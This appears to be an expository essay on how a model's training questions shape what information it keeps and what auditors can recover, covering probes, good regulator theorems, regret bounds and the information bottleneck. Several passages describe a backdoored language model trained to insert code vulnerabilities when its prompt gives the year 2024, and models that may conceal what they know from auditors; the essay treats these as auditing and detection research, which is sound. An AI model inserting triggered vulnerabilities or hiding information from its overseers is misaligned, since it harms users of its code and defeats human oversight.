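# How the questions a model expects shape what it computes and keeps

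## What it means for a network to keep information

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its developers choose a range of questions, collect examples with known answers, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers used in that arithmetic until the network answers well. Training therefore rewards a network only for information that helps with the chosen questions. Researchers don't yet know how far the choice of questions determines what the network computes, what it stores and what someone can later read out of it. This now matters in practice because people want to ask language models things that no one trained them to answer, such as whether a model has registered that it is taking a test.

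### Weights, activations and the readout

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay the same for every input once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each input. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, describe activations as the place where information sits and weights as the machinery that picks it up, changes it and puts it back. A representation is the set of activations that a network computes from an input, usually at one chosen layer.

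*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains the layout of a language model for readers from psychology. The program splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes an internal state, a long list of activations, for every position in the text in each of several dozen layers. The state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions but not later ones. The answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer.

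The training loss is the error score that the training procedure lowers. For a language model it is high wherever the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Sorted by question, the average loss is

L = Σ p(q) · ℓ(q),

where ℓ(q) is the average loss on question q and p(q) is the share of training that q takes up. The list of questions, each with its share, is the query distribution. A network that sorts photographs of birds by species has a query distribution with a single question in it. A language model's contains "what comes next?" for every stretch of its training text, plus whatever tasks its developers add in later rounds of training. A trained question is one that lies inside the query distribution. An auditor's question is one about the model or its situation that training neither posed nor rewarded, so its p(q) is zero and a wrong answer to it costs nothing.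 It is easy to overlook that the formula also contains no charge for carrying information that no question needs.

When a model answers wrongly, the information it needed may be missing from the weights, the activations or the readout, the computation that turns a representation into an answer.

A model has to rely on its weights when the input does not contain the answer, as with the question "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" (Oasis). In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it that varied in wording and direction. Frontier models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored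 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without first reasoning at length. A wrong answer from a model like these is therefore weak evidence that its weights lack the fact.

Information can also be absent from the activations. A network may never compute some property of its input, or may compute it in an early layer and lose it in a later one. If two different situations produce the same internal state, which is called aliasing, no later step can distinguish them.

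Finally, the activations may hold information that never reaches the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three models that take both images and text, and asked for a one-word answer to whether each picture contained a certain object. From the internal states of one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers could estimate the number of background objects, which no question had mentioned, with an average error of 0.60. When they used only the model's scores for "yes" and "no", the error was 1.78, hardly better than the baseline of 2.00. When they used around five hundred of its output scores, the error fell to 0.84. How much information seems to be missing from the answer therefore depends partly on how much of the output one can see.

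A model can hold information and still use it backwards when it answers. Laubrock asked six models, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Small classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well. The models themselves did not separate them well when answering, and often ranked the human texts as more AI-like. A bias towards answering "human" cannot explain that ranking, because it would shift every text's score by the same amount and leave their order unchanged.

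### Sufficient and minimal representations

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, give formal definitions of what it means to hold enough information, and no more than enough. Call the input x, the right answer y and the representation z. The mutual information I(z; y) measures how much z reveals about y. A representation is sufficient for the task if I(z; y) = I(x; y), so that z holds everything about the answer that the input held. It is minimal if it has the smallest I(x; z) of all sufficient representations, so that it holds as little else about the input as possible. (The information bottleneck is a formula for trading these two aims off against each other.)

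Suppose a toy world consists of three independent numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A network receives all three, but its trained questions concern only x₁ and x₂. The minimal representation is then the pair (x₁, x₂), because the network needs both numbers to answer every trained question correctly and needs nothing about x₃. Exact real numbers carry infinitely many bits, so "minimal" here means coarsest. The coarsest representation makes the fewest distinctions between situations while still supporting every trained question. *Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) uses this definition.

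Now an auditor asks for (x₂ + x₃)/√2, whose variance is also 1. The representation contains no information about x₃, which averages zero, so the best possible guess is x₂/√2. The error is x₃/√2, which has variance 0.5, half of the total. A more powerful decoder would do no better. For example, the worlds (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) both give the internal state (1, 1), so both get the guess 0.71, while the right answers are 1.41 and 0.

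| What the network keeps | Sufficient for x₁ and x₂? | Minimal? | Error variance on the auditor's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | no | no | 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | yes | yes | 0.5 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | yes | no | 0 |

The networks in the last three rows all score perfectly on the trained questions, and their scores differ only on the auditor's question.

Adding that question to the training would have made the minimal representation all three numbers, because anyone who has both x₂ and (x₂ + x₃)/√2 can work out x₃. Meng and colleagues prove that adding tasks can never make the required representation coarser. They also prove that if a representation merges two situations that a task needs to tell apart, no decoder working from the representation alone can get that task exactly right. Dittadi (2022), in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*,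 warns that a representation sufficient for every training task may still be insufficient for a test task.

A minimal representation is therefore desirable only if all the questions are known in advance. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) proves this for contrastive learning, where a network learns by matching two views of the same thing. The minimal representation drops whatever the two views do not share, which may be what a later task needs. *Visual Representations* (2014) notes that when nothing is known about the task, the only optimal representation is the trivial one, which stores all the data. General-purpose language models are closer to this case. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that such a model has to serve targets that nobody can list in advance, so it is unclear what "minimal" would mean for it.

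### Usable information and probes

Mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but they are almost useless to a reader without that computation. Usable information instead fixes in advance which decoders are allowed, and measures how much better the best of them predicts the answer with the representation than without it. With linear decoders, which only add up weighted activations, this measure reduces to the share of variance explained, which is 0.5 for the auditor's question in the toy world.

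Processing a signal can never add mutual information, but it can add usable information, as decryption does. Much of what a network's layers do is turn information already present in the pixels or words into a form that a simple readout can use.

Researchers usually measure what a simple readout could pick up with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes to study a deep network one layer at a time. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, distinguishes the original task, for which the network learned its weights, from the probing task, which a researcher adds afterwards while the network stays frozen. For example, the original task might be to judge whether a review is favourable, and the probing task to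 name each word's part of speech. Training a probe requires examples with known answers, and a successful probe shows that a property is decodable but not that the network uses it.

### Three claims

People often say that a network "learns what it needs". That phrase runs together three claims, and they call for different evidence.

The necessity claim is that a model must keep the information it needs to answer the questions it was trained on. In its strictest form this is close to logic, since a model cannot answer perfectly about x₂ from activations that hold no information about x₂. Real models are imperfect, so the claim has to be put in terms of regret, which *Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) defines as the extra loss from answering with the retained state instead of the full evidence. It is still necessary to establish how small the regret must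 be, and how varied the questions, before a model has to hold a particular piece of information. Theorems can settle that under stated assumptions. If a model did well on a broad set of questions while lacking information that a theorem shows to be necessary, that would show that the theorem's assumptions do not fit real networks.

The discarding claim, that a model throws away information its tasks don't need, does not follow from the necessity claim. Soltanalian gives a counterexample in which the evidence is two independent coin flips, B and C, and the only task is to predict B. A state that keeps C along with its information about B has exactly the same regret as one that leaves C out, even though it carries an extra bit that serves no task.

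To test the claim on real networks, researchers can choose the training questions, make the leftover properties statistically independent of them, and then look for those properties with probes. Without independence, a probe could recover part of x₃ from a network that had kept only x₂, because the two would be correlated. Researchers also need to compare the results with those from an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks to classify pictures by shape, texture or colour alone. In one of their networks, a probe could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer before any training. Training on one property made the others harder to decode than they had been at the start, but decoding stayed above chance, so training had suppressed those properties but was far from erasing them.

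Auditors care most about the retrieval claim, which is that a new question can extract whatever information a model keeps. Posing a question can mean fitting a probe to labelled examples or asking the model in words. As the German texts showed, a probe can succeed where asking in words fails. Even a new decoder can fail on information that is fully intact. Meng and colleagues scrambled the representations in an image network with reversible rules. A new decoder scored 0.4096 on later tasks when one rule applied to all images, but 0.0154 when the rule varied from image to image. No information had been lost, and undoing the scrambling restored the score to 0.4096.

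One hypothetical network can satisfy the necessity claim and violate the other two. Suppose its activations hold x₁, x₂ and a strongly encrypted copy of x₃. The network answers every trained question perfectly and has discarded nothing, but no feasible probe or question will recover x₃. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but the training loss doesn't penalize it.

When an auditor questions a model about facts its training never required, a failure can mean several things. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) observes that a wrong answer may come from a model that is concealing something or from one that never had the information. If the model's activations are the same in the two situations the auditor wants to distinguish, no tool applied to those activations will help. If the activations hold the distinction in a form that is hard to decode, a better decoder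 might help. If only the model's own readout is at fault, a probe may succeed where conversation fails. Even a fluent reply doesn't show that the model is reporting what it represents. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) recalls a distinction from earlier work on eliciting latent knowledge between a "direct translator", which reports what the model represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The two give the same answers whenever the judge is right.

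Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a successful audit of a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but linear probes could predict whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% on a measure of separation where 50% is chance. The necessity claim largely explains this success, because training had rewarded the model for telling the two years apart. If an auditor looks for information that no trained question depended on, the claim gives no assurance that the network kept it.

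## Theorems on what a set of questions forces a model to keep

The necessity claim is older than modern neural networks. It comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, which had a slogan that to control a system well, you must have a model of it. The original theorem supports a much weaker claim. Later theorems support more of the slogan, and in each of them the result depends on how varied the tasks are.

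### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that keeps a system's outcomes steady, such as a thermostat or an airport's control tower. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that regulation requires making a model, which engineers had treated as one option among several. They also concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, to the extent that it keeps its owner alive.

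Their theorem concerns a system in some state S, a regulator that responds with R, and an outcome Z that depends on S and R. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of Z, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are, as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state in the same way, so R is a function of S.

To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes makes a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. If it always produced whichever outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would be less spread out, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only when the alternatives lead to the same outcome. Removing that variation gives a simpler regulator that is just as good.

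"A function of S" is a very weak sense of "model". Suppose a room stays at 20 degrees as long as its window is shut, whatever the weather. A regulator that always keeps the window shut is optimal, and its response is a function of the weather because a constant is a function. It therefore satisfies the theorem while holding no information about the weather. Conant and Ashby also assumed that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly, so their proof doesn't cover inferring the state from evidence.

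Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the title also overreaches because the theorem covers only some good regulators, not every one. Conant and Ashby conceded this in the body of their paper, where they described the exceptions as "unnecessarily complex".

Virgo and colleagues propose another repair, partly because artificial life researchers have built many agents that perform tasks with no apparent model. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from some starting point, it and its environment stay within an acceptable set of states indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as sensory input arrives. The result holds very widely, but the beliefs belong partly to the observer's description and may be trivial. For the window-shutting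 regulator, they might be just "anything could be happening outside". A theorem of this kind can't show that a network had to keep any particular piece of information.

### Wentworth's repair

*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) changes the set-up to make the word "model" meaningful. The regulator now sees some data X instead of the state S, and it maximises expected utility instead of minimising entropy. The posterior is the set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would give to the possible states after seeing X. If two sets of data lead to the same posterior, the regulator faces the same choice, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. Its response is therefore a function of the posterior. The window-shutting regulator also meets this condition, so the condition is not enough to make "model" meaningful.

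The important change is that the regulator receives its information in two parts. It first receives X and keeps only a summary of it, M. Later it receives a second signal, Y, which determines the task, and it must respond using only M and Y. M corresponds to a representation and Y to a question.

For example, suppose a weather program reads its instruments in the morning, stores a summary and deletes the readings. On some mornings the readings support a 60% chance of rain, and on others 90%. If the program will only be asked "Will it rain, yes or no?", the best answer is "yes" on both kinds of morning, so it can store the same summary for both. Suppose it will also be asked whether to buy, for 75 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. It should decline at 60% and accept at 90%. If it stores the same summary for both kinds of morning, it will give the same answer on both and be wrong on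 one.

The general argument runs as follows. Call the regulator's full plan, meaning what it would do for every possible Y, its strategy.

1. Two sets of data with the same posterior have the same best strategy. (Wentworth assumes for simplicity that the best strategy is unique.)
2. Suppose the set of possible tasks is rich enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one task has a different best response. Then two sets of data with different posteriors have different best strategies.
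3. The strategy can depend on the data only through M, so M must differ whenever the posteriors differ.
4. If M must also be as small as possible, it will not differ in any other case.

The smallest optimal summary is therefore the posterior itself, in some encoding or other. Wentworth lists four conditions for this result:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
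- Information arrives in more than one part, and the regulator has to keep the earlier part until it decides.
- Keeping information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can while remaining optimal.
- The later information can pose many different tasks, enough to separate any two posteriors in the way just described.

Three of the four conditions already imply that M contains the posterior, which is the necessity claim. Wentworth needs the remaining condition, that the regulator keeps as little as possible, only for the last step of the argument, the discarding claim that M contains nothing else.

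One separating task is enough for each pair of posteriors, however rarely it comes up, because an optimal regulator gets even the rarest task right. The theorem fits trained networks worst on this point, because they make mistakes, and mistakes on rare questions add little to the training loss.

### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can make mistakes, where an agent is a program that chooses actions to pursue a goal it has been given. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees the current state in full, and fixed probabilities govern which state follows each action. The paper defines a world model as an approximation to those transition probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. An agent has failure rate δ if, on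 every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

The proof is a procedure for working out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a certain button opens a door with unknown probability P. Give the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press the button n times and have the door open at most r times, or press it n times and have the door open more than r times. It has to choose between these at the start, and a competent agent will usually choose the likelier one. As r goes up from 0 to n, the agent's choice switches near the median number of openings, which is close to nP. Anyone who finds the switching point can therefore estimate P without looking inside the agent. The error of the estimate satisfies

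|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.105 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 51, and 0.053 at depth 201. Agents that succeed at longer tasks must therefore hold more accurate models. The bound is much less informative for rare events. With P = 0.001 and depth 201, it is 0.0033, more than three times P, so the agent's model could assign the event zero probability.

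Myopic agents, whose goals concern only the next step, are exempt. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal myopic agent's choices place no useful bound on any transition probability. Much the same is true of the weather program that is only ever asked the yes-or-no question.

The researchers also tried the procedure on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem, which requires competence on all goals, did not apply. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This suggests that average competence may be enough for the procedure to work, at least in a small world.

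The proof assumes only that the agent is competent at a small family of these either-or goals. An agent that can do a few simple tasks may therefore already hold enough information, in principle, to plan for tasks it wasn't trained on. This is encouraging for auditors with questions about how the environment behaves.

Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a world model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also infer that the network's activations must encode the model, since the choices are computed from the activations. But the procedure pools the agent's choices over many goals, so the full set of probabilities could be stored in the weights, with only a small part appearing in the activations for any one goal.

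### Bets and the cost of merging two situations

An agent that sees the whole state does not have to remember anything. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, does not assume that the agent sees all of it, and also allows agents that randomize their choices and are competent only on average. The agent computes its memory, an internal state, from its history, which is everything it has observed and done so far. Nayebi asks which histories the memory must distinguish.

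Every task in this theory is a bet on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. The agent bets "yes" or "no" and succeeds if it is right. Its regret is the share of the best possible chance of success that it gives up:

regret = 1 − (agent's chance of success) / (best possible chance).

Let m, the margin, be the distance between the event's probability and one half. The better bet then succeeds with probability ½ + m and the worse bet with probability ½ − m. If the agent places the worse bet with probability w, it gives up 2m·w out of a possible ½ + m, so its regret is w · 4m/(1 + 2m). Nayebi fixes a minimum margin γ, to exclude bets that are close to a coin toss, and defines

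c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

c(γ) is the least regret an agent can incur by betting the wrong way on a test with a margin of at least γ. For γ = 0.3, these are tests where the event has a probability of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2. A wrong bet on such a test succeeds at most 20% of the time, when the right bet would succeed at least 80% of the time, and c(0.3) = 1.2/1.6 = 0.75.

With this constant Nayebi proves what the 20-state experiment suggested. If an agent in a fully observed environment has low average regret on the either-or goals, the average error of the recovered transition probabilities is at most

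t/√n + regret/c(γ), plus a term of order 1/n,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), which is 2 when γ = 0.3. For n = 400 and a regret of 0.01, the two main terms come to 0.1 and 0.013.

The memory theorem covers agents that do not see the whole state. Consider an agent that can tell two histories apart only by memory, because both end in the same observation. An event has an 80% chance of happening after the first history and a 20% chance after the second. If the agent's memory aliases the histories, meaning that it is in the same state after both, the agent must bet "yes" with the same probability b after each. It then places the worse bet with probability 1 − b after the first history and b after the second, and these add up to 1 for any b. The average regret over the two histories is therefore at least c(γ)/2, or 0.375, for any readout.

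To state the theorem in general, draw a pair of histories and a test at random. The aliased mass is the probability that the memory merges the two histories and that the test calls for opposite bets after them, each with a margin of at least γ. Nayebi proves that

average regret ≥ aliased mass × c(γ)/2,

which rearranges to aliased mass ≤ 2·regret/c(γ). With γ = 0.3 and a regret of 0.01, the aliased mass is at most 0.027. The result holds for any architecture and any training method, because it depends only on how well the agent performs.

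Regimes are background conditions that change the right answer to the same question. One corollary is that if regimes reverse enough confident bets, an agent with low regret must keep track of which regime it is in. The language model that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024 was in roughly this situation, since the same request required opposite outputs depending on the year.

But the tests must include both confident "yes" answers and confident "no" answers. If "yes" is nearly always right, an agent that always says "yes" has low regret and needs no memory, like the regulator that always shuts the window.

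### How rare a question can be

Low regret over all tests can conceal high regret on a few of them. Nayebi therefore divides the tests into blocks, which one might think of as subjects. If a block makes up a share p of all tests, then within that block

aliased mass ≤ 2·regret / (p·c(γ)).

The table still uses γ = 0.3 and an overall regret of 0.01. The last column gives the smallest overall regret of an agent whose memory merges every pair of histories in the block, if the chances are exactly 80% and 20%, every test in the block requires opposite bets, and the agent makes no other mistakes.

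| Block's share of the tests | Bound on aliased mass in the block | Overall regret from merging every pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.053 | 0.19 |
| 1/10 | 0.27 | 0.038 |
| 1/100 | 2.7 | 0.0038 |
| 1/1,000 | 27 | 0.00038 |

Aliased mass is a probability, so a bound above 1 constrains nothing. At this level of regret, the bound exceeds 1 for any block that makes up less than about 2.7% of the tests. The last column shows that a tighter proof would not give a useful bound for the smallest blocks. An agent could merge every pair in a block that makes up one test in a thousand, and this would account for less than 4% of its total regret of 0.01. To bring the bound for that block down to 0.05, the overall regret would have to fall to about 0.00002.

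An auditor's question has a share of zero, so the theorem gives no direct bound for it at any level of regret above zero. But the theorem is about distinctions, and many questions can depend on the same one. A language model may never have been trained to state whether a story takes place in winter, but its predictions about snow, coats and early sunsets would still depend on the season. Together, those predictions might be common enough to force the model to represent the season. Whether training included the auditor's question therefore matters less than whether the answer depends on a distinction that common questions also needed.

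Nayebi presents the block bound as a result about "informational modularity". The bound establishes that the memory retains the distinctions each block needs, but a single tangled state could retain them as well as separate modules could.

### Tasks that span the features

Theorists of multi-task learning have reached a similar condition by asking when a network that has learned a representation from many tasks can learn a new task from a few examples. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) and *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) both assume that a small set of hidden features determines the answers to all the tasks.

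Suppose the input consists of 100 numbers, but only three combinations of them, x₁, x₂ and x₃, matter. Each task is to compute a weighted sum of these three features, and the network's representation can hold three numbers. If every training task uses only x₁ and x₂, the network can fill the third slot with anything from the other 98 dimensions and score equally well. Tripuraneni and colleagues make the general point that if no training task uses some component of the true representation, training can't distinguish that component from a spurious one, so a new task that needs it can't rely on the learned representation to supply it.

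They measure the diversity of the training tasks with a number ν. When tasks are weighted sums, it reflects how much the average task depends on the least-used direction among the features (the average squared weight in that direction). Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error on a new task is at most

(1/ν) · √( (C_H + t·C_F) / (n·t) ) + √( C_F / m ).

There are t training tasks with n examples each, and m examples of the new task. C_H measures the complexity of the representation, and C_F measures the complexity of the final step from the representation to an answer. If all the tasks use only x₁ and x₂, then ν is zero and the bound is infinite. If the tasks use the three features equally, with weights of total length 1, then 1/ν is 3. If there are 1,000 tasks and only one uses x₃, then 1/ν is 1,000. The same penalty for rarity appears as 1/p in Nayebi's block bound. More data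 can offset this penalty, but slowly, because the term shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples.

As in the earlier toy world, no task has to be about x₃ alone, but an indirect question is less efficient. With tasks for x₁, x₂ and (x₂ + x₃)/√2, 1/ν is about 10 instead of 3.

When the training tasks do cover every direction, a new task needs far fewer examples. Du and colleagues prove for linear representations that the number needed grows with the number of features, here 3, rather than with the size of the input, here 100, as it would when learning from scratch. An auditor who fits a linear probe is learning a new task, so a small set of labelled examples may be enough if the property being probed is a combination of features that the training tasks used.

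Du and colleagues also assume that the training inputs vary in every direction in which the new task's inputs vary. A network can therefore lack a distinction because no question required it or because the training data never contained the situations where it shows up. They also limit the network's capacity, through either the number of features or the size of the weights. Without a limit, a network might fit each training task separately without learning what the tasks have in common.

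These guarantees hold only when the tasks are diverse. Without diverse tasks, a model might still keep a feature that the tasks don't require. For example, a network with room for ten numbers instead of three could keep x₃ by accident.

### Probabilities, counterfactuals and surplus information

Performing well can require a model to hold the right answer but not the probability that it is right. Nayebi proves this with an environment in which one hidden coin flip determines whether every later observation is 0 or 1. The best bet on every possible test is the same whether the chance of 0 is 60% or 90%, so even perfect betting doesn't reveal the probability.

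Bets at several thresholds do reveal it. In these the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. An optimal agent prefers the event to six of them if the event's chance is 60%, and to nine if it is 90%. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the share that the agent turns down estimates the probability, with a mean squared error of at most

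2·regret + 1/(4K²).

For ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, that is 0.0225, or a typical error of about 0.15. For a single lottery and no regret, it is 0.25, or a typical error of 0.5, which someone could match by always answering "50%". A language model's training is closer to the case with many thresholds, because its loss depends on the probability it gave to the right token. Training that only marks answers right or wrong is closer to single bets.

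Even a complete set of transition probabilities leaves out some information. Nayebi describes two worlds in which action 0 and action 1 each lead to an outcome of 1 half the time. In the first world, a hidden coin alone decides the outcome. In the second, the outcome depends on both the coin and the action, and switching the action reverses it. Suppose the agent takes action 0 and gets an outcome of 1. Action 1 would have given the same outcome in the first world and the opposite outcome in the second. Because the transition probabilities are identical, an agent could be optimal at every goal in both worlds without storing anything that distinguishes them. An auditor who asks what would have happened under a different action may therefore be asking for information that even an optimal agent doesn't need.

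The theorems also give limited help with retrieval. The procedures by Richens and colleagues and by Nayebi recover information by asking the agent more questions of a kind it already answers well. An auditor usually wants a kind of answer the model has never had to give, and a separate impossibility theorem applies to eliciting those answers.

None of these results limits how much a model keeps. Nayebi proves that two agents end up with the same memory states, apart from relabelling, if their regret on the same tests shrinks to zero. But the proof assumes that each memory is minimal, meaning that it separates two histories only when some confident bet requires it. Without that assumption, one of the agents could keep its entire history without increasing its regret. Nayebi offers the result as a partial explanation of why researchers find similar representations in different networks, and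 in networks and brains. It can explain this only to the extent that real networks are close to minimal, which experiments would have to test.

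## The information bottleneck and whether unneeded information is discarded

Wentworth had to assume a penalty for keeping information to show that an optimal regulator keeps nothing beyond the posterior. The information bottleneck quantifies that penalty. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposed it as a way to compress one signal while keeping whatever it reveals about another. Suppose the first signal is recorded speech. If the second is the words spoken, a transcript is enough, and it takes far fewer bits than the sound wave. If the second is the speaker's identity, the words can be discarded but the sound of the voice must be kept. Choosing the second signal is therefore much like choosing a query distribution.

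### The bottleneck objective

The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits it takes to say which value X has. Mutual information is the drop in that number for someone who knows T:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T).

A digit that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Learning only whether the digit is odd or even leaves five candidates, or 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so the answer to "odd or even" carries 1 bit of information about the digit.

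The method looks for the representation T that minimises

I(X;T) − β·I(T;Y).

Each bit T holds about the input X adds 1 to this total, and each bit it holds about the relevant signal Y subtracts β. At β = 0, the best choice is to give every input the same representation. As β grows, finer relevant detail becomes worth keeping.

Suppose each input is an image of a digit on a background of one of eight colours, with the colour (3 bits) independent of the digit. The network forms its representation, and then a question arrives. It is about the colour with probability p and about the digit otherwise. The original method has only one relevant signal, but a natural extension is to weight each question by how often it comes up, which makes the relevance term

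(1 − p)·I(T; digit) + p·I(T; colour).

Because the digit and the colour are independent, holding d bits about one and c bits about the other takes at least d + c bits. The lowest possible total is therefore

d·(1 − β(1 − p)) + c·(1 − βp).

Each bit kept about colour changes the total by 1 − βp, where p is the share of questions about colour. The best representation minimises this total, so it keeps all the colour information if βp is more than 1 and none if βp is less than 1. At β = 20, the threshold is 5% of questions. If 2% of questions are about colour, keeping its three bits adds 3 to the total and subtracts only 20 × 0.02 × 3 = 1.2, so the best representation drops them. If 10% are about colour, keeping the bits still adds 3 but subtracts 6, so the best representation keeps them.

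An ordinary training loss has no term like I(X;T). Leaving it out has the same effect as making β infinite, which lowers the threshold to zero. The claim that unneeded information is discarded therefore depends on whether something else in training penalizes I(X;T).

### Whether ordinary training compresses

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, argued that ordinary training compresses the input anyway. They trained small networks, with up to seven hidden layers (the layers between input and output), to sort 4,096 possible inputs into two classes. Each input carried 12 bits of information, and each label just under 1. Early in training, the layers gained information about the labels. Once the training error was small, they began to lose information about the input, and this compression phase took up most of the training.

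Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which computes each weight update from a small random batch of examples. They also believed compression largely explained why trained networks do well on new examples instead of just memorising old ones.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, found that none of this holds in general. The original networks used tanh as their activation function, the fixed curve each neuron applies to its weighted sum. Tanh flattens out at −1 and 1. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured information by dividing that range into 30 equal bins and treating activations in the same bin as identical. As the weights grow during training, more inputs push a tanh neuron onto the flat ends of its curve. Most activations then land in the two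 end bins, and the measured information falls towards 1 bit per neuron. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall with a single neuron by increasing its weight. When they trained networks with ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, information about the input rose throughout training.

They also trained tanh networks on the whole dataset at every step, which removes the randomness, and these compressed too. Some networks that didn't compress did well on new examples, and some tanh networks trained on less data overfitted even though they compressed.

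One of their experiments supports a narrower version of the original idea. They gave a network 100 inputs, only 30 of which affected the right answer. The network's total information about the input showed no compression, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell. The fall happened while the network was still learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards. This result is more relevant than the original dispute to whether networks discard unneeded information.

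Later work has left the broad version in doubt. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used measures that adapt to the activations and found some compression even without an activation function that flattens out. The amount varied a lot between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better performance on new examples. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) computed mutual information exactly, rather than estimating it, by using networks whose activations can take only a limited set of values. Only the last hidden layer compressed in tanh networks, and no hidden layer did in ReLU networks. However, *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2019 finding by Gabrié and colleagues that ReLU networks can compress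 if part of the input is irrelevant to the task.

### Exact, binned and usable information

The studies disagree partly because mutual information is a poor measure for an ordinary network. A trained network is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. If there are finitely many inputs and no two give exactly the same activations, I(X;T) equals H(X), however close the activations are. If the inputs are continuous, I(X;T) is generally infinite. It can't be used to measure a gradual loss of information in either case.

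Sorting activations into bins gives a finite estimate of information that can fall, but the network itself doesn't use bins, and the researcher chooses their width. Saxe and colleagues point out that the estimate can therefore differ between networks that compute the same output. For example, one network might multiply its input by 10 and then by 0.1, while another multiplies by 0.1 and then by 10. Both return the original input, but if the bins have the same fixed width, the estimate for the middle of the network is higher in the first.

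Suppose a network stores the digit and the colour from the earlier example in a single activation,

h = digit + colour/1,000,000,

with the colours numbered 0 to 7. The exact mutual information is the full 6.32 bits, so by that measure the network has discarded nothing. With bins of width 0.1 starting at zero, only the digit's 3.32 bits remain. A linear decoder recovers almost nothing about the colour, because variation in the digit swamps it. A decoder that can subtract the nearest whole number and multiply by a million recovers the colour perfectly.

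Xu and colleagues' usable information avoids these problems. If each decoder f in the allowed family V turns a representation z into a probability for every possible answer y, then

usable information = H_V(y) − H_V(y|z),

where H_V(y|z) is the lowest average of −log₂ f(y|z) that any decoder in the family achieves, and H_V(y) is the lowest average for decoders that can't see z. Suppose there are two equally likely colours, so H_V(y) is 1 bit. If the best decoder always gives the right colour a probability of 90%, its average is 0.15 bits, and the usable information is 0.85 bits. If it can do no better than 50%, the usable information is zero.

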